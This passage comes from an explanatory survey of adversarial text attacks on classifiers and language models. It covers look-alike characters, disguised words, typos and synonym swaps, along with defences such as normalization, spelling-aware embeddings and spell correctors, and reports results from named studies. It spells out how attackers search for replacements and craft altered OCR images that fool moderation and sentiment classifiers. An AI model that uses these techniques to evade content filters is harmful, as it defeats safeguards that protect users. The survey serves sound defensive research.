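| The same symbol between all letters | Separator removal |
| A space between all letters | Separator removal |
| An invisible "zero-width" space between all letters | Separator removal |
| Punctuation at irregular places | Spelling-aware embeddings |
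| Spaces at irregular places | Spelling-aware embeddings |
| Letters from neighbouring keys | Spelling-aware embeddings |
| Swapped letters | Spelling-aware embeddings |
| Repeated or missing vowels | Spelling-aware embeddings |

Unicode canonicalization replaces each look-alike character with its ordinary equivalent, using a public table on the Unicode website and a list of 38 character combinations that the team wrote. Separator removal first joins runs of single characters. It then looks for words in which at least half of the characters are neither letters nor digits, typically because one symbol fills every second position, and deletes that symbol. A word with one stray comma doesn't meet this condition, so irregular punctuation is not removed.

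Both rules take little computation and barely changed the results on ordinary English posts. Other languages need more care, since stripping accents turns the Spanish "año" (year) into "ano" (anus), which an abuse filter could wrongly flag. Eger and colleagues found that rule-based recovery slightly hurt results even on English text, because it damaged the occasional foreign word.

For the remaining five disguises, Bhalerao and colleagues designed embeddings that change only a little when the spelling does. They chose about 385 reference words with varied spellings and described every word by its similarity to each of them:

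similarity = length of the shorter word / edit distance

A word identical to a reference word scores twice its length. If "like" is a reference word, "like" scores 8, "lime" scores 4/1 = 4 and "share" scores 4/4 = 1. A small network then learns from neighbouring words in the posts how to turn these scores into an embedding that reflects meaning as well as spelling.

The method worked well for letters from neighbouring keys, which moved a word's embedding by only 1.5% of the average distance between two random words. The older FastText method, which builds embeddings from short letter sequences, moved it by 23%. But spaces inside a word moved the new embeddings of dictionary words by 104%, so a split word was no closer to the original than a random word was.

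Spelling-aware embeddings tolerate typos, but they can also confuse different real words, because many are spelled alike. Bhalerao and colleagues count 26 dictionary words one character away from "like", and they expect "probable" and "provable" to get identical similarity scores.

For the final test, they disguised every word longer than two characters, using one of the ten methods chosen at random for each word. The figures are AUC scores.

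| Classifier | Ordinary posts | Disguised posts |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling-aware embeddings with both rules | 0.704 | 0.673 |
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT with both rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| FastText | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| FastText with both rules | 0.792 | 0.751 |

The spelling-aware classifier's score fell the least on disguised posts, but it was also the lowest on ordinary posts. FastText with the two rules scored higher on disguised posts than the spelling-aware classifier did on ordinary ones. The FastText version in the table was trained on 10,000 posts, but a version trained on 5,000 also scored higher, with 0.723 on disguised posts. Bhalerao and colleagues emphasize that their pipeline fell only from 0.70 to 0.67 while FastText fell from 0.76 to 0.64, but their pipeline used the rules and that version of FastText did not.

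The rules alone recovered about three quarters of what FastText had lost, even though they address only half of the disguises. Adversarial training without the rules achieved much less, probably because there are too many possible disguises for a few thousand examples to cover. A FastText model trained on 5,000 ordinary and 5,000 disguised posts scored only 0.649 on disguised posts.

### Recovering the disguised word

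Large language models may be able to work out a disguised word without any rules. *Close or Cloze?* (Moffett and Dhingra, 2025) tested this separately from the ability to guess a word from its context. (A cloze test asks people to fill in missing words.) The study disguised 7,911 words in nine ways, grouped into respellings that sound alike, typos and look-alike characters, and asked models to name the original. Five people did the same for 500 words each. The table gives the percentage of words shown without context that were recovered, for models that had seen no examples of disguises.

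| Reader | Sound-alike spellings | Typos | Look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72.3 | 56.9 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4 | 69.4 | 66.2 | 74.5 |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 69.9 | 59.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 56.6 | 54.7 | 40.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.2 | 50.0 | 32.8 |

People did worse here than the VIPER test might suggest. They had no surrounding sentence to help them and had to get the whole word right. They recovered fewer than half the words when look-alikes were chosen by the pixel measure. Replacing characters this freely can make a word unreadable, in which case it no longer counts as disguised.

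GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 are closed models, available only through OpenAI's service, while anyone can download Llama 2 and Mistral. The performance gap between the two groups was widest for look-alike characters. Size may explain part of it, since larger models generally did better within each family. But Moffett and Dhingra couldn't rule out that the closed services clean up unusual characters before the text reaches the model, in which case part of GPT-4's score would come from a rule like Facebook's. All of these models date from 2023, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

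Context helped models recover disguised words, but they still missed many. Moffett and Dhingra disguised one word in each of 5,000 abstracts of scientific papers and showed three open models the whole abstract. When the disguise used look-alike characters, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 recovered 57% of the words in isolation and about 74% in context. For Mistral, the share rose from 48% to about 62%. Llama 2 recovered in context only half of the words it had missed in isolation, and it missed 8% of the words it had recovered in isolation.

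These failures carried over to moderation. Moffett and Dhingra had the models judge whether 2,830 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, and disguised an increasing share of the words, starting with those that most affected a separate hate-speech classifier's output. When look-alike characters disguised half of the words, Mistral's average AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.65. Typos lowered it to 0.67 and sound-alike spellings to 0.70. The smaller Llama 2 model's AUC fell only from 0.77 to 0.73, and look-alike characters hurt it no more than sound-alike spellings did. Nobody relabelled the disguised comments, so some errors may reflect text that had become ambiguous.

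As a defence, Moffett and Dhingra trained a 580-million-parameter version of ByT5, the byte-level model described earlier, to restore disguised words. This version has less than a tenth as many parameters as Mistral. It rewrote every word containing a character outside ASCII, the set of 128 codes that covers unaccented English, and Mistral then classified the repaired comment. This raised Mistral's AUC from 0.65 to 0.77, recovering 80% of the AUC lost to the disguised words.

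That result depends on ByT5 having been trained on the same kinds of disguise. When trained only on look-alikes chosen by Unicode name, it restored 98.0% of words disguised that way but 12.4% of those disguised with pixel neighbours. Moffett and Dhingra conclude that it probably memorizes the replacements, as Liu and colleagues suspected their image-reading classifier did. The shield also skips words that contain only ASCII characters, so a digit in place of a letter, as in "h3llo", wouldn't trigger it. In 22.5% of its errors on look-alike characters, ByT5 produced a different English word, which gives the classifier no sign of an error.

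### Reading text as a picture

Pixel-based language models go further than visual embeddings by not using character codes at all. PIXEL draws the text as an image, cuts the image into patches and learns language by reconstructing hidden patches, much as BERT learns by guessing hidden words. If a font draws the Latin and Cyrillic e identically, PIXEL receives the same image for both, so swapping one for the other can't affect it. Adding an accent to a letter would change only a few pixels.

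Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared PIXEL with BERT on typing errors, but not on look-alike characters, in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*. They trained both models on 24,000 clean examples per task and tested them on film reviews and the three-label sentence-pair task described earlier. They used the program MulTypo to add realistic typos at four rates, up to 40%. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes RoBERTa for reference.

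| Task and model | Clean | 10% typos | 20% typos | 40% typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews: BERT | 92.3 | 87.5 | 84.2 | 73.5 |
| Reviews: PIXEL | 85.5 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| Reviews: RoBERTa | 93.9 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 86.1 |
| Sentence pairs: BERT | 76.2 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 58.1 |
| Sentence pairs: PIXEL | 62.2 | 61.1 | 60.5 | 57.8 |
| Sentence pairs: RoBERTa | 83.2 | 77.4 | 72.8 | 67.2 |

At the highest typo rate, BERT lost 20.4% of its clean accuracy on reviews and 23.7% on sentence pairs, while PIXEL lost 3.5% and 7.2%. Typos also lengthened BERT's input by almost 30% but left the number of patches PIXEL used nearly unchanged.

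But PIXEL started so far behind BERT that it overtook it only on reviews with the most typos. On sentence pairs, BERT was still slightly ahead at a 40% typo rate, and RoBERTa beat PIXEL at every rate on both tasks. For ordinary typos, switching to a better text-based model therefore helped more than switching to pixels. Look-alike characters might favour PIXEL more, since they change the character codes a lot but the image very little.

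PIXEL is also harder to train for a particular task. Tang and colleagues tried six learning rates, which set how far each training step adjusts the model, with ten runs at each. All 60 BERT runs succeeded, but every PIXEL run failed at the lowest and highest rates, as did one or two of the ten at each rate in between. In a longer comparison, successful PIXEL runs typically needed 21 passes through the training data to reach their best result, compared with 3 for BERT. PIXEL also needs more labelled examples. Going from 2,000 reviews to 8,000 raised its accuracy by 12 points and BERT's by only 2.

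Some failures are hard to spot during training. In ten PIXEL training runs on the same 24,000 reviews, every run classified more than 99.8% of the training reviews correctly. Eight runs classified between 85% and 88% of new reviews correctly, but the other two classified only about 68% correctly.

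## Look-alike words compared with synonyms: which shifts predictions more

A look-alike word, such as "beast" for "best", is a real word that differs from the intended one by a letter or two. Unlike most misspellings and disguised characters, it therefore passes a dictionary check and reaches the model as an ordinary token. Synonyms are ordinary tokens too, but a simple argument suggests that look-alike words should shift a classifier's prediction more:

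1. Spelling is a poor guide to meaning, so a word that looks like "best" is, in meaning, close to a random draw from the vocabulary.
2. The model gives the new word its own embedding, which holds no trace of the intended word.
3. An attacker picks synonyms for their closeness in meaning, so their embeddings should resemble that of the original word.
4. A look-alike word should therefore change the model's input, and so its prediction, more than a synonym does.

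A bag-of-words classifier, one of the simplest kinds, makes the argument easy to follow. It ignores word order and gives every word a fixed weight, which is positive for words typical of good reviews and negative for words typical of bad ones. It adds up the weights to get a total z, and the probability that the review is positive is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Replacing one word changes z by

weight of the new word − weight of the old word

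Suppose that a review has a total of 1.0 and contains the word "fun". The weights below are invented.

| Replacement for "fun" | Weight | New total | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| "enjoyment" (synonym) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 69% |
| "fund" (neutral look-alike) | 0 | −0.2 | 45% |
| "junk" (negative look-alike) | −1.5 | −1.7 | 15% |

Most words are not typical of either kind of review, so their weights are near zero. Replacing a word with a typical look-alike therefore does about as much harm as deleting it. Attackers, however, carefully choose look-alikes that also add evidence for the wrong label, which does more harm than deletion.

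### Spelling as a guide to meaning

Song and Shmatikov (2018) state in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* that how alike two words look implies nothing about how close they are in meaning. They did not measure this, but it is plausible for short words. "Gun", "sun", "fund" and "junk" are all within two edits of "fun", but their meanings have little in common.

Longer words have fewer neighbours, and many of those belong to the same word family. "Recommends", "recommended" and "recommender" are all within two edits of "recommend", but hardly any unrelated words are, apart from "recommence". Even a short word such as "run" has "runs" among its nearest neighbours.

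Replacing a word with another from the same family should barely change its embedding. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested whether the distance between embeddings can separate true synonyms from other replacements. A perfect test would score 1 and, by their account, guessing would score 0.5. Distance scored 0.90 against random common words but only 0.43 against words from the same family, because those words tend to be even closer to the original than true synonyms are.

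Words with similar spellings can also be opposites, since English often forms an opposite by changing a prefix. Song and Shmatikov collected 120 of these pairs, including "ascend" and "descend", from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. They allowed up to two edits for words of at most five letters, three for words of six to nine letters and four for longer words. Words from this list appeared in 28% of the emails (2,207 of 7,945) in a public collection of Hillary Clinton's correspondence.

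These opposites also differ from random words, because they usually fit the same sentences as the original word but reverse the sentiment a classifier is supposed to judge. The first premise is therefore only roughly true, since related words should do less harm than random ones and opposites may do more.

Cao, Gesang and colleagues (2024) claim in *TSCheater* that Tibetan syllables that look alike also have similar meanings, at least to some extent. This is nearly the reverse of the premise that look-alikes differ in meaning. A Tibetan word consists of one or more syllables, and many of the script's letters look alike. The team drew 18,833 syllables as images, compared them with an image-matching formula and used pairs that scored above 0.8, where 1 means a perfect match.

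The evidence given for this is indirect. After an attack replaced syllables with look-alikes, the altered texts still had a similarity of 0.95 to 0.99 to the originals, measured with a Tibetan language model's embeddings. But this measure compares whole texts, in which most syllables may be unchanged, not the meanings of individual syllables.

Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words in English news items and compared a stretch of text around each replacement with the original. Similarity mostly stayed above 0.80 even when the replacements were random common words, and opposites scored about as high as synonyms. A high similarity score can therefore accompany a complete change of meaning, so the Tibetan claim remains untested.

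### What remains of the intended word

The second premise holds for the embedding table if both words are single tokens, because the row for "beast" has no built-in connection to the row for "best". It is weaker for long words that the tokenizer splits into shared pieces, and weaker still for character-level models and FastText, where words with similar spellings start out with similar representations.

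The premise also covers only the first step of the computation. BERT and larger language models then combine each token with its neighbours, which can reveal the intended word. This evidently happened in the 8 of 14 models that handled Altıntaş and colleagues' substitution of "weak" for "week". A bag-of-words classifier can't make this correction because it treats each word separately, so the argument is strongest for the simplest classifiers.

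### Synonym attacks mostly don't use synonyms

The third premise is true of real synonyms, but attack programs rarely use them. Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 altered news items from an attack on a BERT classifier that sorted news by topic. The attack program, PWWS, takes its replacements from WordNet without checking which sense of a word the sentence uses. For example, replacing "recommend" with "commend" in "I highly recommend it" would roughly keep the meaning, but PWWS treats "urge" as an equally good replacement, even though WordNet lists it under a different sense of "recommend".

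Of the 26,600 words that PWWS replaced, it swapped 20% for synonyms in the right sense, 75% for synonyms in the wrong sense, and about 4% for other forms of the same word.

Other programs look for replacements among a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding table, or use BERT to predict which words would fit in its place. For every word that another attack program had changed, Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates by each method and used WordNet to sort them by type. The table shows the average number of each type among the 30.

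| Source of candidates | Synonym, right sense | Synonym, wrong sense | Opposite | Same word family | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest embeddings | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, original word hidden | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, original word visible | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Nearest embeddings give poor synonyms because words with very different meanings, like "fast" and "slow", can appear in similar contexts. The table uses embeddings designed to push opposites apart and pull synonyms together, a correction that ordinary embeddings lack. The candidates included no opposites, but only about one in 30 was a synonym, usually in the wrong sense.

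BERT has a similar limitation. When a word is hidden, BERT predicts words that fit the rest of the sentence, whether or not they keep the original meaning. For example, it could complete "The film was ___" with "wonderful" or "terrible".

Attack programs usually filter their candidates, but the filters miss many bad ones. Embedding distance barely separates synonyms in the right sense from those in the wrong sense, scoring 0.63 where guessing would score 0.5. Many programs also require a minimum similarity between the altered sentence and the original, but they set it at about 0.85 or lower, which random words can often meet. One program adds a grammar checker, but when Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker found an average of only 0.97 errors.

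These counts are somewhat uncertain because a program, not a person, decided which sense each word had, and WordNet doesn't list every replacement that a reader would accept. Chiang and Lee didn't ask people to judge the words in the "other" column. But even if valid synonyms made up twice the counted share in the PWWS attack, most of its replacements would still be wrong.

A "synonym attack" can replace a word with a synonym for the wrong sense of that word. Such a replacement probably shifts the prediction more than a true synonym would, and the attacker keeps the replacements that shift it most. So even if look-alike words and synonym attacks do equal damage, look-alike words could still be much more harmful than true synonyms.

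### Choosing the most harmful look-alike

Song and Shmatikov's main experiment shows how much damage look-alike words can do when an attacker chooses them for their effect. The researchers attacked classifiers that receive their text from Tesseract, a widely used open-source program that turns pictures of pages into text (optical character recognition). They tried to change the picture so slightly that a person would still read the original words while Tesseract produced different ones.

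The attack first selects the text Tesseract should output. For each word in the original text, it tries every vocabulary word within two edits of that word as a replacement. It keeps the replacement that most lowers the classifier's score for the correct label. It then sorts the words by the size of this drop and makes the replacements in that order until the classifier fails.

The next stage alters the picture. If x is the original picture and t′ the chosen text, the program looks for a picture x′ that minimizes

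c × L(Tesseract's output for x′, t′) + ‖x′ − x‖²

L measures how far Tesseract's reading is from the chosen text, and ‖x′ − x‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. The constant c sets the balance between the two. The two-edit limit helps at this stage because turning a word into one that looks similar takes smaller changes to the picture.

Song and Shmatikov tested a bag-of-words classifier on short film reviews, where it was normally 78.4% accurate, and a small neural network on longer reviews, where it was 90.1% accurate. They attacked 1,000 correctly labelled reviews of each length. In the short reviews, replacing an average of 30% of the words lowered the score for the correct label below 0.1. In the long reviews, replacing 1% to 2% of the words lowered that score below 0.01.

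They then made altered pictures for 250 successfully attacked reviews of each length. Tesseract produced the chosen text for 92% of the short reviews and 88.7% of the long ones, and the classifiers' accuracy fell from 100% to 5% and 0% respectively. Accuracy started at 100% because the test used only reviews that the classifiers had originally labelled correctly. The replacement words were already known to change the classifiers' predictions, so the final figures mainly measure how well the pictures made Tesseract produce those words.

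One printed example is a favourable review of the film *On Guard!*. Tesseract's output differs from the original in six of 43 words, with "fun" becoming "junk" and "best" becoming "mess". The score for "positive" falls from 0.91 to 0.07. The total z, as used in the earlier example, falls from 2.3 to −2.6, an average of about 0.8 for each replaced word.

Two of the six changes turn "of" into "too" instead of replacing praise with criticism. "Of" carries almost no sentiment, so "too" itself presumably makes the classifier's prediction more negative, perhaps because critics often complain that a film is too long or too slow. The attack program found such words by using the classifier's scores, without needing any information about their meaning.

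The method also worked with more than two labels. For 500 messages from online discussion groups on four topics, the program replaced words to try to make the classifier assign each message to each of the three wrong topics. It succeeded in at least 97.5% of cases for every pair of topics, replacing 5% to 34% of the words on average.

These results show that many texts contain enough words with harmful look-alikes, but not that look-alikes do more harm than synonyms. Song and Shmatikov did not run the same search with synonyms. There are also many more words within two edits of a word than true synonyms for it, especially if the word is short. As with the misspellings of "beautiful", more candidates give the attacker a better chance of finding one that works. A fair comparison would use the same number of look-alikes and synonyms.

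### Side-by-side comparisons

Several experiments have applied spelling changes and word replacements to the same texts. Zhou and colleagues tested BERT without any defence on short film reviews, long film reviews, and sentences that it had to label as acceptable or unacceptable English. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

| Change | Short reviews | Long reviews | Acceptable English |
|---|---|---|---|
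| None | 92.3 | 94.3 | 85.2 |
| Letter inserted | 65.0 | 85.9 | 11.6 |
| Letter deleted | 65.4 | 86.0 | 14.1 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 67.7 | 85.7 | 18.1 |
| Word with a similar embedding | 65.6 | 86.2 | 8.2 |
| Random word | 53.9 | 84.7 | 8.6 |

These results seem at first to contradict the argument. On short reviews, which average 19 words, inserting letters did almost the same damage as substituting words with similar embeddings, and swapping letters did slightly less. On long reviews, which average 262 words, all the results were within 1.5 points of one another, probably because the rest of the review provides enough evidence for the label.

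But the comparison doesn't test look-alike words against synonyms, as the argument requires. "Beast" and "bets" are real words, but most random letter changes produce non-words. Inserting one letter anywhere in "best" gives 126 different strings, of which only about five are English words, and longer words usually give fewer English words. The three rows for letter changes therefore mainly measure the effect of non-word misspellings. The row for similar embeddings doesn't measure synonyms either, since it includes replacements such as "way" for "best".

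The results for random words may be more informative. If a look-alike word is close to a random word in meaning, its effect should be closer to that of a random word than to that of a typical misspelling. Random words lowered accuracy on short reviews to 53.9%, nearly 12 points below the result for words with similar embeddings. This supports the argument that look-alikes shift predictions more than synonyms, but only if look-alikes are in fact close to random in meaning. The attacker also had many more random words than real look-alikes to choose from, so the drop in accuracy probably overstates the effect of look-alikes.

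In *Benchmarking Popular Classification Models' Robustness to Random and Targeted Corruptions*, Desai, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2020) did not search for the most harmful replacement, so their results are closer to the effect of a typical change. They tested FastText and a small neural network that reads text one whole word at a time, in both directions, on short and long film reviews, business reviews and encyclopedia entries. They changed one, three, five or eight words in each text, choosing them either at random or with LIME, which estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction.

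The changes included spelling errors, unnecessary or odd characters and words, and randomly chosen WordNet synonyms. The spelling errors and odd characters affected both classifiers strongly, and the synonyms affected them less. Desai and colleagues think the synonyms had less effect because they usually keep the meaning of a text. Accuracy fell most on short reviews with eight altered words, by up to 11.1% for FastText and 37.9% for the neural network.

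The spelling errors included homophones, words that sound the same, such as "brake" and "break". These are real words, and many also look alike. The overall comparison combines them with missing, repeated, swapped and mistyped letters, which mostly produce non-words, so it supports the view that spelling errors do more harm than synonyms but doesn't show how much of the harm comes from real words.

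Desai and colleagues also deleted words instead of changing them, which helps separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of misleading evidence. Deleting the eight most important words from short reviews lowered the neural network's accuracy from 89.5% to 70.0%, a smaller drop than the most damaging alteration caused. For this classifier, some alterations evidently did more than remove information. Deletion hurt FastText more than any alteration did, lowering its accuracy from 86.7% to 71.4%.

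Oddly, the neural network's accuracy on short reviews rose by 4.8% as Desai and colleagues replaced more words with synonyms. They suggest that some synonyms expressed the sentiment more clearly. The set of reviews may also have changed. When deleting words, they skipped texts with too few suitable words, and if they did the same when replacing words, the test with eight replacements used a different set of reviews from the test with one.

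The Tibetan experiment comes closer to testing real look-alikes, because every replacement came from the list of Tibetan syllables. Cao and colleagues compared three sources of replacements on news titles sorted into 12 categories and on texts with positive or negative sentiment. The table gives averages over the four language models they tested on each task.

| Source of replacement syllables | Accuracy lost, titles | Accuracy lost, sentiment | Letters changed, titles | Letters changed, sentiment |
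|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar embeddings | 35 points | 22 points | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Masked language model | 54 points | 43 points | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Look-alike syllables | 53 points | 38 points | 2.4 | 3.5 |

In all eight tests, replacing syllables with look-alikes did much more damage than replacing them with syllables that have similar embeddings. Look-alikes did slightly less damage than replacements suggested by a masked language model such as BERT, but changed only about half as many letters. These results are the best support for the argument among these experiments, although neither of the other two methods supplies true synonyms. Replacing one real syllable with another can also produce a Tibetan word that doesn't exist, so some of the changes resemble non-word misspellings.

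Two studies from 2026 measured how changes to the input affect language models that continue a text, not classifiers. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) altered 300 passages from Wikipedia and compared what GPT-2 wrote after the original and altered versions. They measured the difference as the edit distance between the two continuations divided by the length of the longer one, so 0 means identical and 1 means completely different.

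| Share changed | Typos | Random words | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.514 | 0.205 | 0.130 |
| 30% | 0.796 | 0.569 | 0.421 |
| 50% | 0.852 | 0.661 | 0.543 |

The typo column isn't directly comparable with the others because its percentages refer to characters, while theirs refer to words. If 5% of characters are wrong, about 23% of five-letter words contain at least one error (1 − 0.95⁵), so 30% synonyms is a fairer comparison for 5% typos. The typos still changed the continuation more (0.514 compared with 0.421), although they probably damaged fewer words.

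Random words and synonyms are easier to compare, and random words had a larger effect at every rate. This again supports the argument if look-alike words resemble random ones. However, WordNet has no synonyms for words such as "the" and "of", so part of the gap may be due to the program replacing fewer words than the stated rate when it used synonyms.

Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, measured the effect of such changes on the next word that a model predicts. They trained four small language models with different designs, including a new one of their own called ProtoT, and gave them 500 pairs of sentences for each type of change. The measure is based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities P and Q with their average M:

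½ × Σ P log(P/M) + ½ × Σ Q log(Q/M)

It is 0 if the model makes the same predictions for both sentences, and higher values mean a larger shift.

| Model | Synonyms | Typos | Changed word form |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-style | 0.145 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
| Mamba | 0.013 | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| DeltaNet | 0.636 | 0.626 | 0.667 |
| ProtoT | 0.113 | 0.207 | 0.050 |

Typos shifted the predictions more than synonyms did in three of the four models, and in DeltaNet the two shifts were almost equal. One of DeltaNet's results for another type of change is 1.066, above the standard formula's maximum of 1, so the team must have scaled it differently. The scale therefore needs some caution, but the comparison within each row is still meaningful.

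Changed word forms, the equivalent of replacing "run" with "runs", also shifted the predictions more than synonyms did in three of the four models. The form of a word determines which words can follow it grammatically, so changing it can matter for predicting the next word even though forms of the same word have very similar embeddings. Word form should matter much less for deciding whether a review is positive, which is a reason not to apply these results directly to classifiers.

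### When a changed label is correct

All of these experiments measure how much a prediction shifts. But as the change from "not" to "now" showed, a new label is an error only if a reader would still give the text its original label, which depends on whether the reader notices the new word or reads it as the original.

Sometimes the reader can tell which word was intended, as in "Old-form moviemaking at its beast", where the familiar phrase "at its best" makes the slip obvious. In other sentences, the reader sees only the new word. In an example from Song and Shmatikov, a sentence that begins "I am glad that" is changed to begin "I am sad that". Both words fit, so a reader would not suspect an error unless the surrounding text was clearly cheerful. When the reader has no reason to suspect an error, a sentiment classifier is right to change its label.

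Attacks that choose words only by their effect on the classifier are particularly prone to changing a text's meaning. A word with the opposite sentiment that fits the sentence is very effective, but readers are also likely to take it at face value. Researchers who count every changed label as a success will therefore overstate the classifier's weakness most for the replacements that seem most powerful. Synonym attacks have the same problem, since they can turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it".

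Zhou and colleagues' test of acceptable English is an extreme case, in which BERT's accuracy fell from 85.2% to between 8% and 18%. This drop may overstate BERT's failure, because a sentence with a misspelled or random word often is unacceptable English, and changing the answer from "acceptable" to "unacceptable" may have been correct. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can easily affect whether a sentence is acceptable, yet they score the answers against the original labels.

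You can't tell from the size of a shift whether the meaning changed. Yordanov and colleagues also tested changes that should alter the predictions, such as adding or removing a negation. In the LLaMA-style model, negation shifted predictions by only 0.028 on average, compared with 0.227 for typos. The two tests used different sentences, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the model's predictions evidently didn't shift in proportion to the change in meaning.

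Altered pictures differ from both situations because the reader and the classifier receive different texts. In one of Song and Shmatikov's examples, the picture shows an email about President Obama's decision to "increase" the number of American troops in Afghanistan, but Tesseract outputs "decrease" instead. Someone who reads only the output has no reason to doubt that word.

A label based on Tesseract's output can be wrong for the picture but right for the text the classifier received. In the film review, for example, "junk" and "mess" are reasonable evidence of a negative opinion, so the error came from Tesseract. The experiment therefore shows a danger in using text recognition before a classifier, but is weaker evidence that the classifier itself handles look-alike words badly.

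The attack requires a complete copy of the recognition program, and the altered pictures did not work on other programs. Tesseract often rejected pictures whose changes were large enough to survive printing and scanning, although at least one printed word did fool it. Song and Shmatikov present the changes as minor, but they did not test whether readers noticed them or still read the original words.

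Few studies have asked people to check whether real look-alike words preserve a text's label. Readers in Pruthi and colleagues' study nearly always recovered the original sentiment, but the altered words in their reviews were mostly misspellings. Zhou and colleagues did not ask anyone to relabel their altered texts. Desai and colleagues assumed that a synonym would almost always preserve the label, but Chiang and Lee's findings make this doubtful when a program chooses synonyms without considering word senses.

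Cao and colleagues asked people to rate altered Tibetan texts from 1 to 5, and accepted those that scored 4 or 5. Look-alike replacements accounted for 377 of the 593 accepted texts, but this total combines two versions of the attack, one replacing syllables and the other whole words. The syllable version produced 162 accepted texts, slightly fewer than the 167 from the attack that used similar embeddings. The counts also depend on how many texts each attack supplied for rating, and a high rating doesn't show that a reader would give the text its original label.

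A direct test of the claim would replace one word in a sentence with, in turn, a real word that looks like it, a synonym that fits the sense, and an unrelated word of similar frequency. To measure the typical effect, the test would choose replacements without consulting the classifier. To measure the worst effect, it would choose the replacement that shifts the prediction most from a list of candidates of each type, with all lists the same length. People would label every altered sentence, and a changed prediction would count against the classifier only if they gave the sentence its original label.

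## Correcting the spelling before classifying

Misspelling attacks work because the classifier doesn't match "beuatiful" to "beautiful" the way a reader does. An obvious defence is to run the text through a spelling corrector before classifying it. The classifier doesn't have to change, and one corrector can serve many classifiers.

The simplest corrector looks up each word in a dictionary. If the word isn't there, it finds the dictionary words within one or two edits and picks one, usually the most common. A context-aware spell checker also uses the neighbouring words, so it can change "frm" to "farm" after "dairy" and to "firm" after "law". A trained word recognizer is a neural network trained on sentences with deliberately added errors. It predicts the intended word at every position, even where the existing word looks correct.

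### Spell checkers against two attacks

Gao and colleagues put a simple corrector, the Python package autocorrect, in front of a word-level classifier that sorted news items into four topics. The classifier was 88.5% accurate on unaltered items. The table shows its accuracy on items altered by DeepWordBug.

| Edit to each chosen word | Without corrector | With corrector |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | 12.3% | 82.1% |
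| Swap two letters | 14.8% | 77.3% |
| Replace a letter | 12.3% | 74.9% |
| Delete a letter | 14.1% | 62.4% |
| Replace two letters | 11.9% | 54.5% |
| Delete two letters | 14.3% | 33.7% |

Without the corrector, all six edits did about the same damage, as they usually do to a word-level classifier. With the corrector, accuracy depended on how much of the original word remained. Inserting a letter keeps all the original letters in order, but deleting one makes the word harder to identify, since "fn" could be "fun", "fan" or "fin". After two deletions per word, accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

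DeepWordBug altered these texts to fool a classifier that had no corrector. An attacker who knew about the corrector could choose deletions, so the better figures in the table are weak evidence of how well the corrector would work against such an attacker.

Li and colleagues tested a context-aware spell checker from Microsoft against TextBugger. The table gives the range of attack success rates across five classifiers for each task.

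| Task | Without spell checker | With spell checker |
|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 70% to 100% | 21% to 32% |
| Short film reviews | 66% to 99% | 29% to 38% |
| Abusive comments | 58% to 82% | 15% to 43% |

Li and colleagues don't state which texts the later percentages are based on, so the size of the drop is approximate. As with DeepWordBug, the attack was not adapted to the spell checker. The checker helped least with some of the abuse detectors, where it corrected fewer than 40% of the swapped letters.

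### A recognizer trained on damaged words

Pruthi and colleagues built their defence on a word recognizer that Sakaguchi and colleagues designed in 2017. It represents each word as three blocks of 66 numbers, with one number per possible character in each block. The first block marks the word's first letter, the middle block counts the inner letters regardless of their order, and the last block marks the last letter.

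"Beautiful" and "beuatiful" both start with b, end with l and have the same seven letters in between, so they produce the same 198 numbers. Swapping inner letters therefore can't affect the recognizer. But "trial" and "trail" also produce identical numbers, and only the surrounding words can distinguish them.

A recurrent network reads these numbers in both directions, one word at a time, carrying information from each word to the next. At each position it predicts one of 10,000 words or outputs "unknown". Pruthi and colleagues trained it to recover the original words of film reviews after randomly swapping, deleting or inserting letters, or replacing them with neighbouring keys. This training requires no sentiment labels, so any correctly spelled text will do.

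About 5% of the words in the test reviews never appeared in the training reviews. Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways to handle a word that the recognizer doesn't know:

- Pass the word on as it is, including any misspelling.
- Replace it with a neutral word, "a", which is about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- Ask a broader recognizer, trained on a larger collection of reviews with about 78,000 different words.

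The table shows BERT's accuracy on short reviews with each version. It includes After the Deadline, the best free context-aware spell checker the researchers found, and adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the classifier's training data.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
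| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recognizer, word passed on | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recognizer, broader model | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recognizer, neutral word | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

This is a harder test than the previous two, because the attacker searched for edits that fooled the corrector and classifier together. Adversarial training barely helped. The classifier learned to handle the misspellings it had seen, but not misspellings of new words. Pruthi and colleagues think the recognizer did better because it learns directly to restore words.

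### Why the most accurate recognizer protected less

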